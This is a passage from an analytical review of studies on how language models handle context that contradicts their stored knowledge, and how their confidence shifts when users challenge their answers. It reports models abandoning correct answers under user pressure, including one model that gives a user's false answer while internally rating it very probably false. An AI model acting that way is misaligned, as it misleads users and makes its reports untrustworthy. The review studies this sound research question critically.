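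Comparing each kept answer with its own earlier probability reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten stored answers start at 0.6. After the model reads the contradicting text, five rise to 0.7 and five fall to 0.2, below the probability of the answer in the text. The five answers the model keeps have each gained 0.1, but the average change across all ten is a loss of 0.15. A fair test therefore has to follow every stored answer, including those the model abandons.

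### Probability and odds can move in opposite directions

Even for a single answer, the result depends on the measure. These are invented probabilities for one question:

| | Question alone | With contradicting text |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Context answer | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| All other answers | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The stored answer's probability has risen by 0.05, but the context answer is now more probable. The stored answer's odds against the context answer, which are the ratio of the two probabilities, have fallen from 20 to 0.9. Both probabilities rose as the total probability of all other answers fell. The text therefore raised the probability of the stored answer but weakened the model's preference for it over the context answer.

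Such a rise may have nothing to do with contradiction. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt alone can make the same answer much more probable. The "other answers" also include other ways of beginning a reply. A passage about capital cities, for example, might make a model more likely to reply with just the name of a city, which would raise the probability of every city.

Added text can also make a model less likely to give its stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models did not use their stored answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, whether or not the passage was relevant. To isolate the effect of contradiction, researchers would have to compare the contradicting text with a neutral text of similar length and style, as well as with the question alone.

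### What ClashEval measured

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether a model's confidence in its stored answer predicts whether it adopts the answer in a document. They used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for a particular use. GPT-4o's stored answer was 20 mg and the correct answer was 30 mg. The model accepted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

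The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, differed widely. When only the stored answer was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When only the document was right, both models gave the document's answer about 90% of the time.

Token probabilities were available for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For each question, Wu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the stored answer's tokens with no document in the context. They sorted the questions into ten bins by the resulting probability and counted how often the model adopted the document's answer in each bin. The more probable the stored answer, the less often the model adopted the document's. The fitted lines had slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, a model would adopt the document's answer 36 percentage points less often when its stored answer had a probability of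 0.9 than when it had a probability of 0.1.

This is the selection effect in real data. The probabilities on the horizontal axis were all measured before the model saw the document, so the graph cannot show whether the document raised or lowered them. The relation also depended on the instructions. In a test on GPT-4, the model switched answers less often, and the slope was steeper, when it was prompted to use its own judgement than when it was prompted to follow the document strictly.

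High confidence also protected errors. Llama 3's stored answers had an average probability of 0.73, but only 23% of them were right.

Wu and colleagues compared probabilities with and without the document on the same question, but they did so to choose between the model's two replies. Their program picked the reply with the higher average token probability, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because probabilities were distributed differently when a document was present, a second version compared each reply's percentile among replies of the same kind, with or without a document. Accuracy rose to 75.4%, but GPT-4o wrongly kept its stored answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

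This method compares the probabilities of two different answers when the document changes the model's reply. It measures how the document changes the stored answer's probability only when the model keeps that answer, and Wu and colleagues do not report those cases separately.

### The "Dunning-Kruger" claim

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little competence in a field to overestimate it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, applied the name to language models. They asked eight models questions without context, divided the answers into right and wrong, and repeated each question with three passages that supported a different answer. The passages were false where the stored answer was right and true where it was wrong. The measure was the memorization ratio,

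MR = f_m / (f_m + f_s),

where f_m is how often the model gives its stored answer and f_s how often it gives the passages' answer. Replies that match neither do not count. The table gives the ratio, in per cent, on two sets of trivia questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

| Model | NQ, stored answer right | NQ, stored answer wrong | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
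| FLAN-T5-XL | 7.2 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.8 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 10.3 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 15.9 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.1 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.5 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18.1 | 50.7 | 19.6 | 39.4 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that capable models may lack confidence in their correct knowledge but persist in their errors. Only ChatGPT sticks to its wrong answers much more than to its correct ones on both datasets. For Llama 2 13B, the gap is 9 points on NQ and 2 on TriviaQA. For most of the other models, it is close to zero or reversed.

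The passages may explain part of ChatGPT's gap. ChatGPT wrote the false passages, under instructions meant to make them coherent and confusing, while the true ones came from Wikipedia. The false passages may have influenced its answers more because they were in its own prose, or because they addressed the questions more directly. The marking may also have contributed. When ChatGPT answered the NQ questions without a passage, its answers matched the reference answer exactly in only 26% of cases, but contained 60% of the reference's words on average. If the marking counted some long-winded right answers as wrong, keeping them was reasonable. On the questions where its stored answer counted as wrong, its replies after the true passages contained more of the correct answer's words (63%) than of the stored answer's (39%).

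The ratio is calculated from counts of answers, not from probabilities. Yet Jin and colleagues infer from larger models' higher ratios that a model "gains greater confidence in its internal memory" as its size and capability increase. They are comparing large models with small ones, but a reader could easily think they mean that a single model becomes more confident when it meets a contradiction. Later summaries also refer to confidence. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes the result as higher confidence in wrong stored knowledge than in the external context.

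Jin and colleagues also plotted the models' confidence scores (log-likelihoods) with and without the conflicting passages. They divided the NQ answers into four groups by whether the stored answer was right and whether the model kept it. FLAN-T5's scores rose consistently when the passages were added. Llama 2's rose significantly only when true passages led the model to replace a wrong answer. Scores were notably high for wrong answers that the models kept, which Jin and colleagues interpreted as overconfidence. The selection effect would produce high scores in that group even if the passages had not changed the scores.

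These plots come closest to a before-and-after measurement, because an answer that the model kept is the same in both conditions. The description of Llama 2 suggests no clear rise for kept answers, while the description of FLAN-T5 suggests they may have risen. However, the plots show the spread of scores in each group and do not trace individual answers. They also have no neutral passage for comparison, and the groups of kept answers leave out every stored answer that the model abandoned. Jin and colleagues interpret FLAN-T5's rise as a sign that it trusts external evidence and lacks confidence in its own beliefs.

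In their illustration of a single conflict, a model keeps its stored answer without gaining confidence in it. The model's stored answer to a question about the latest Nobel Prize in physics is "Benjamin List", but the passages support "Pierre Agostini". Adding the passages to the prompt raises the logit of "Pierre" and lowers the logit of "Benjamin", but "Benjamin" stays ahead by a smaller margin, so the model still gives the wrong answer.

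Their remedy for such cases uses the difference between the two conditions. At each step, the program chooses the token y with the highest value of

s_with(y) − α · s_without(y),

where the two scores are the token's logits with and without the passages and α is a number such as 0.5. Log-probabilities give the same choice as logits, so we can apply the rule to the earlier football example, where text B lowered Argentina from 0.70 to 0.45 and raised Spain from 0.05 to 0.40. With α = 0.5, Argentina scores −0.62 and Spain 0.58, and the model would switch to Spain. The gains in practice were small. On NQ questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, the share of the correct answer's words in its replies rose from 43.6% to 45.7%.

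To apply the rule, the program has to calculate scores for the same tokens with and without the passages, which is most of what a direct test needs, but the paper reports only how well the final answers did. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues publish the probability of the same stored answer before and after a contradiction for each question. A direct test would score one fixed wording of the stored answer after the question alone, after a neutral passage and after a contradicting passage. It would do this for every question, whatever the model finally answered, and would also score the context answer. Later studies of these conflicts mostly record which answer a model gives, or how far its whole distribution moves, so they can show when a model gives its stored answer but not whether the contradiction made that answer more probable.

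### The three regimes

Whether stored answers win depends heavily on how researchers set up the conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, sorts the experiments into three kinds, which it calls regimes:

1. The prompt contains one document and a question. What matters most is how coherent the document is.
2. The prompt also brings in the model's own answer, for instance because the model gave it earlier in the conversation. What matters most is how well the model learned the fact.
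3. The instructions tell the model which source to use, and this outweighs the other influences.

The experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, split into three equal groups by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which stands in for how often the fact appeared in the training data. The contradicting document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

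| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, well known | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

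When given only a document and a question, four of the five models almost always gave the document's false answer, no matter how well known the subject was. When the model's own answer was also in the conversation, all of them except Gemini kept well-known facts clearly more often than obscure ones. Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave its answer essentially every time, while the opposite instruction cut Claude's rate to 8%. When DeepSeek's own answer was in the conversation, about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so not giving the document's answer did not always mean keeping the stored one.

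The difference between obscure and well-known subjects is another form of the selection effect. The answers that a model kept disproportionately involve facts that probably appeared often in its training data. Jin and colleagues found the same tendency in older models, which relied on supplied text for obscure subjects and more on their own knowledge for popular ones. But page views measure a subject's popularity rather than the model's confidence, and neither experiment measured how that confidence changed from one prompt to the next.

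The regimes may explain why earlier studies disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed a contradicting text about 96% of the time. Both studies used single documents, but Longpre and colleagues only replaced the name of the answer in an existing passage. The rest of the passage still fitted the original answer, so it was less coherent than the fluent passages in the later study. The number of passages also matters. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100, models gave a memorised answer in under 3.6% of cases.

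The coherence explanation is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it. All of the preprint's documents are single assertive sentences, and the explanation is based on comparing two studies that were three years apart and used different models.

The preprint also reports the reverse of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In one version of the second regime, the prompt quoted the model's stored answer back to it, added the false sentence and repeated the question. Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed differences in the same direction, but these were at most 4.5 percentage points and none was statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that a model tends to be right about facts it has learned well, and is also less likely to change its answers about those facts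 when the prompt contradicts them.

This result weakens the Dunning-Kruger claim but doesn't refute it, because the two experiments contradicted wrong answers in different ways. Jin and colleagues gave the model true passages when its stored answer was wrong. This experiment gave the model a randomly chosen false alternative whether its stored answer was right or wrong. A model might well give up a wrong answer for one alternative but not for another. The two experiments also used different models and prompts.

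A third study, *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026), found that whether a model knew the answer beforehand had little effect on how readily it accepted the text. Together, the three results suggest that correctness is a poor guide to which stored answers a model will keep. ClashEval's slopes suggest that the answer's probability is a better guide. Whether a model seems more likely to keep correct answers or wrong ones will then depend on how often its confident answers are right.

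### When the task decides which source should win

Many experiments ask a model to answer from a passage, so its stored answer counts as interference. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model stuck to it across several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then paired the question with a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

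Contradicting passages made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but they greatly lowered accuracy when the task required the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on such questions with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. The drop from 89.2% somewhat overstates the effect of contradiction, since the agreeing passage contained the stored answer and may have helped. Comparing the two contradicting passages avoids this problem and still shows a 38-point difference.

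Stored knowledge also interfered on questions that the models had to answer from the passage alone. Sun and colleagues found that every model did worse when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The same model therefore gave up its stored answers too easily in one task and relied on them too much in another, so a single rate of keeping the stored answer can't describe its behavior. Neither pattern by itself implies that contradiction changed the model's confidence in what it had learned.

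GPT-5.2's heavy losses seem to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, but the two tests used different models and quite different materials. The plausible passages came from question sets with more than one acceptable answer, supported by real sources, whereas GPT-5.5 saw one invented sentence and a warning about errors. Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instructions, which changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage.

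Repeating a contradicting passage made models rely on it more, about as much as adding an explanation of why it disagreed with the model's belief. This helped when models had to answer from the passage. When they had to use their own knowledge, the explanations hurt their performance, and repetition distracted them less than the explanations did.

### Facts that change over time

A sensible reader would accept a new report about a footballer's club, which can change, more readily than one about his birthplace. If language models behave the same way, contradicting text should override their stored answers mainly on facts that can change.

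Augenstein describes an experiment that found the opposite. It used DynamicQA, a set of questions about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Her group measured a *persuasion score*, which approximates how far the meaning of a model's likely answers shifts when competing text appears. False text shifted models more on the facts that never change. A fact's changeability predicted the score better than its popularity did.

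Like the parametric knowledge score, the persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. This may explain why the DynamicQA results seem to conflict with ClashEval, where initial confidence clearly predicted which answers models kept. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the DynamicQA study found almost no correlation (0.003) between the persuasion score and semantic entropy, its measure of the model's initial uncertainty. The persuasion score's correlation with changeability was 0.27 in absolute value. A confident answer is harder to displace but has more probability to lose, and these two tendencies could offset each other in a measure of total change.

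Wallat and colleagues studied the final answers instead. They collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, after the training data of almost all the tested models ended, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. A language model wrote short paragraphs that supported either the true answer or a plausible false one. When given false paragraphs about stable facts, six reasoning models gave the false answer in 58% to 94% of cases and their own earlier answer in 17% to 43%. These categories overlap. A small Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning gave the false answer in 94% of cases and its earlier answer in 17%, which adds up to 111%. Some of its earlier answers must therefore already have matched the false one, so it may have resisted the text in fewer than 17% of cases.

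With true paragraphs about changed facts, the models kept their earlier answer in only 5% to 19% of cases. The paragraphs about the other kind of fact were false, so this difference does not by itself show that the models behave like the sensible reader, or contradict the DynamicQA result. When Wallat and colleagues compared false paragraphs about both kinds of fact, the models accepted them at similar rates.

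The models' written reasoning shows that identifying a fact as stable did not lead them to favour the stored answer. In a sample of reasoning about stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned whether the fact could change in 79% of cases but used this to resolve the conflict in only 3.5%. The smaller Qwen3-8B mentioned a conflict in just 17% of cases, although the sample was built so that it had half of the answers stored. Another language model classified the reasoning, and its judgements matched those of human readers 94% of the time when Wallat and colleagues checked them.

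Asking the models to consider whether an answer might change helped more with changed facts than with stable ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of correct answers on changed facts rose from 64% to 75%, but the model accepted false paragraphs about stable facts as often as before, just under 58% of the time.

### How the wording of a belief matters

Rephrasing a contradiction without changing its content can affect the result. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The claim that London is the capital of France might appear as a plain statement, a command to remember it, a citation of an authority, a rumour or the opinion of somebody's brother.

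After each expression, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer, Paris, and one about the false answer, London. It counted as persuaded only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London. Commands, formal language, appeals to authority and the tone adults use with small children were especially persuasive. Reports of another person's belief, hedged claims and counterfactuals were especially weak. Larger models followed the claims less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less than base models.

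Some of the weak forms never assert the false claim. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while Paris is the capital, and a counterfactual describes what would be true in other circumstances. A model that still answers Paris after such a sentence may have understood it correctly, without being especially confident in its stored answer. The scoring also counts a model as unpersuaded if it answers yes to both questions, even though it has not consistently kept its original answer.

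The 19 types also included sarcasm. "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" names London but implies that the claim is absurd, so a model that recognized the sarcasm might reasonably give Paris a higher probability afterwards. Du and colleagues' yes-or-no test cannot detect such a rise, because a model that already answered "Paris" would just answer "Paris" again.

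## How confidence changes when the model's own answer is challenged

A document can contradict a model's stored knowledge before the model answers, but in a conversation the challenge usually comes afterward. The next prompt then contains both the model's earlier reply and the user's objection. Either can change the model's confidence, so a rise in confidence after the objection doesn't show which one caused it. To separate the two effects, researchers need some prompts with the reply but no objection, and others with the objection but no reply.

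### Hiding a model's answer from it

Unlike a person, a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the prompt includes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to hide a model's answer from it. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave the chosen option, after temperature scaling.

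A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another language model, the adviser, and stated how often the adviser was right, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx". The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer freely. This gave 36 conditions (2 × 3 × 6), and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

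The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. The value for no advice with the answer hidden is calculated here from the published averages.

| Advice | Own answer shown | Own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | near 0% |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice. Gemma sometimes changed a hidden answer without receiving any advice, because of random sampling and the altered prompt.

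The researchers also tracked Gemma's confidence in its first choice on every question, including those where it later switched. This avoids the selection effect of looking only at the answers a model keeps. In a regression, seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21. Opposing advice lowered it by 0.48, and agreeing advice raised it by 0.09.

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of the visible answer choice-supportive bias, which is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. This effect could easily be mistaken for a response to contradiction. If a study measured confidence after the bare question, and again after a challenge with the answer still in view, its result would include the 0.21 increase from the visible answer. The right baseline is no advice, and compared with that, opposing advice lowered confidence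 in the first answer.

### How far advice should move confidence

Bayes' theorem gives the change that an ideal observer would make. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. With two options, the confidence afterwards should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a] if the adviser disagrees, and

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)] if the adviser agrees.

If a model's prior confidence in its answer is 0.80 and an adviser is right 70% of the time, the adviser's disagreement should lower that confidence to 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, and agreement should raise it to 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90. An ideal observer therefore changes its confidence more after disagreement, so a model that loses more confidence than it gains is not necessarily biased.

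Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change by the ideal change, using the trials with the answer hidden. The last two columns of the table apply each model's average ratio to the example, so their values are illustrative, not measured.

| | Ratio, opposing advice | Ratio, agreeing advice | 0.80 after opposing advice | 0.80 after agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
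| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

All three models adjusted their confidence by roughly the right amount after agreement, but by two to three times too much after disagreement. In the example, an ideal observer would keep its answer, while each of the models would switch.

The ratios are somewhat fragile. When a model is almost certain, or the adviser barely beats chance, the ideal change is close to zero and even a small observed change produces a huge ratio. The confidence level at which Gemma switches is a sturdier test. By the formula, an ideal observer should switch only when p is below a. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched half the time at these levels:

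| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions does no better than chance, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still usually followed this advice when its confidence in its own answer was below a switching point of 0.77. The rate at which Gemma changed its answer dropped steeply above this and the other switching points.

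The benchmark assumes that the adviser's stated accuracy holds for every question and that its mistakes are independent of the model's. Independence is doubtful because, according to the prompt, the adviser had learned from the same data as the model. But even correlated mistakes could not justify following an adviser that was only guessing.

In an ordinary chat, the model's answer is visible, and the choice-supportive bias works against the overreaction. The next table gives the average difference between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence. A positive value means overconfidence.

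| Model | No advice, hidden | No advice, shown | Opposing advice, hidden | Opposing advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B's bias towards its own answer and its overreaction to opposing advice almost cancel out on average. Someone who tested the model only with opposing advice and its own answer visible might therefore conclude that it weighs criticism sensibly. GPT-4o's bias towards its own answer was too weak to offset its overreaction. It changed its answer after opposing advice in 84% of trials when the answer was shown and 88% when it was hidden.

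The experiment also included OpenAI's o1-preview and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden, but its token probabilities weren't available. The DeepSeek model changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%), so it apparently couldn't use the advice at all.

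### Why seeing the answer matters

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was not just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answers in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answers in 8.8%.

Models might also keep a visible answer because they trust text in the prompt over what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

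The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to stay consistent with its own choices. However, the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer little weight. Attributing the answer to a model of equal, known accuracy would be a better test.

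### Does a challenge ever backfire?

Opposing advice lowered confidence on average but could strengthen particular beliefs. Psychologists call it a backfire effect when evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested four models for this effect using 12 health claims. Four claims were clearly false (such as "5G signals break up DNA"), four exaggerated a real effect, and four were broadly defensible but stated in absolute terms.

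Each model rated a claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), then wrote a counter-claim against its own position. The next prompt included the model's rating and reasons, followed by the counter-claim with a source and evidence. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4). The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people (level 1) to a large randomised trial (level 4). Every claim therefore had 16 combinations of source and evidence.

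Qi and Lerman's measure, *trust elasticity*, is

TE = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e),

where s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, a is the level of authority and e the level of evidence. The sign d is +1 if the first rating was 4 or lower and −1 if it was higher. A positive score therefore means that the model moved towards the counter-claim, and a negative score means backfire.

The main text reports no consistent backfire. Only five of the 48 averages, each for one model on one claim, were negative, and these were small (−0.02 to −0.16). The models hardly moved on the clearly false claims and moved towards the counter-claim on most of the others.

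The appendix seems to contradict this because it describes strong backfire, with scores as low as −2.00 for Grok 3 and −6.00 for Llama 3.3 70B on a claim about stretching before exercise. But −6.00 is impossible under the definition. A model that starts at 5 or above can move at most two points further up, and one that starts at 4 or below can move at most three points further down. The appendix text probably uses the raw change in rating, without the sign d. In that case, −6.00 means Llama went from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" in response to a Reddit user who cited a pilot study. That would be complete persuasion, which fits Llama's strongly positive average of +1.49 for the stretching claim.

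Dividing by a · e also makes the scores hard to interpret, because the formula alone can produce a high score for weak sources. If a model moved two points in all 16 combinations of source and evidence, its score would be 2.00 for the weakest combination and 0.125 for the strongest, with an average of 0.54. Grok's averages for the claims about ketogenic diets and fasting were 0.54 and 0.55.

Ratings can also miss a rise in confidence, because a model that already strongly disagrees with a false claim has no lower rating to give. Qi and Lerman used a more sensitive measure for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama: the entropy of the probabilities over the seven ratings. When they challenged Qwen's view of taking cold baths after training, its entropy fell from 0.65 to 0.43 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In their appendix, they interpret this as firmer commitment, in line with backfire. But entropy alone doesn't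 show which answer became more probable. Qwen moved towards the counter-claim on this topic, with an average score of +0.46, so it may well have become surer of its new position.

The study also tested whether internal uncertainty predicts how far a model moves. For Qwen, the size of the score correlated with the difference between its stated confidence and the certainty implied by its entropy (r = 0.18). For Llama, it correlated with the change in entropy (r = 0.19). Each measure explains about 3–4% of the variance. Qwen's correlation also changed sign between groups of claims, from −0.41 on the clearly false ones to +0.45 on the exaggerated ones. The 192 data points behind each correlation come from 12 claims and so aren't independent, which means the study overstates their statistical significance.

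### Saying "you're wrong" without saying what's right

Opposing advice in these experiments both rejected the model's answer and pointed to another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and the study then varied the follow-up message while keeping those first answers fixed.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
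|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the true answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong, gives the true one | 65 | 15 |
| States a false answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong, gives a false one | 0 | 30 |

In all seven models that Tran compared, supplying the true answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Adding "you are wrong" to the true answer corrected only eight more errors. These results are good evidence for Tran's conclusion that the supplied answer changes the model's answers, but the claim that the user's disagreement does not is too strong. Disagreement with no alternative made Qwen abandon 60% of its right answers while correcting only 15% of its wrong ones. Most of these changes were for the worse because the model had no information about what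 to change its answers to.

Qwen lost 77 right answers when the user only stated a false answer but, unexpectedly, just 30 when the user also called Qwen's answer wrong. The open criticism may have made Qwen more resistant to the false answer, though the wording of the messages also differed in other ways.

Disagreeing with a model's answer to a yes-or-no question also gives it the alternative, since telling it that "no" is wrong implies "yes". *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) used yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and had two reasoning models criticise each other's answers when they disagreed. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. Unlike a bare objection, these critiques contained arguments that a model could check.

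In Tran's tests, Qwen made 81 errors that persisted when it was asked the same question again. Repeating the question further, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the true answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Tran then gave four models sentences from real documents. A sentence that contained the true answer corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors, and one without it corrected 20 of 330. On questions that the models had answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

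### Four signals after the same message

Tran also measured four confidence signals in the same conversations: Qwen's stated confidence, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, P(True), and a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations of the first answers. Tran did not retrain the probe afterwards. Each signal refers to the model's current answer, so if the model switches, the signal describes a different answer in the second reply than in the first. The table shows the average changes from the first reply to the second.

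| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the model | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Says wrong, gives a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says wrong, gives the true answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After a user merely asked again, Qwen's token probability rose but its stated confidence fell. Token probability probably rose because text repeated from the prompt is easy to predict, which would be another form of the effect that Kumaran and colleagues found for visible answers. The fall in stated confidence seems peculiar to Qwen2.5-7B. It didn't appear consistently in other models, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages.

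When a false suggestion from the user led Qwen to replace a right answer with a wrong one, P(True) for its answer fell by 0.845 on average. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, P(True) must have averaged 0.155 or less afterwards, so Qwen was giving the user's answer while rating it as very probably false. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's assessment of the facts has changed.

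The probe's score, which is meant to reflect internal confidence, rose by 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong after Tran asked again, but the probe had been trained on those same questions. On questions not used to train it, the score rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B. The change was indistinguishable from zero for Qwen2-7B, and the score fell for Mistral 7B and Phi-4. The follow-up messages used repetition and agreement, so these results are not evidence about contradiction.

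Before collecting data, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17. Tran reports the failed prediction and describes the comparison of the four signals as exploratory.

### What asking for confidence does

Asking a model to state its confidence can change how it responds to a challenge. Research on people suggests that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more resistant to persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether the same is true of six language models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, and received up to four persuasive messages in favour of the wrong answer. In half of the tests, the model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer.

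Asking models for their confidence lowered their resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The largest drop was for Qwen 2.5 7B on hate speech, from 61.1% to 4.9% with no special persuasion strategy. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. Resistance rose mainly in Mistral 7B and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which started with the lowest resistance. On general facts, Mistral's resistance rose by 36.3 points from 8.9%.

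The count is weak evidence for a general rule, because 12 or more decreases out of 18 would happen by chance about 12% of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. The effect is more convincing in some models, where it is large and consistent. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, became less resistant in all 21 combinations of question set and persuasion strategy. The resistance score is also flawed because it counts questions that the model got wrong from the start as resisted. It is calculated as 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong. If asking for confidence changed a model's initial accuracy, that alone would change its score.

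The confidence ratings moved in the direction Kumaran and colleagues' results would predict. For answers the model eventually changed, the average rating started at 4.2 and fell with each persuasive message until the change. Ratings stayed high for answers that never changed. Huang and colleagues suggest using a falling rating as an early warning. But asking for ratings made most of the models easier to persuade, so monitoring confidence this way might cause some of the failures it is meant to detect.

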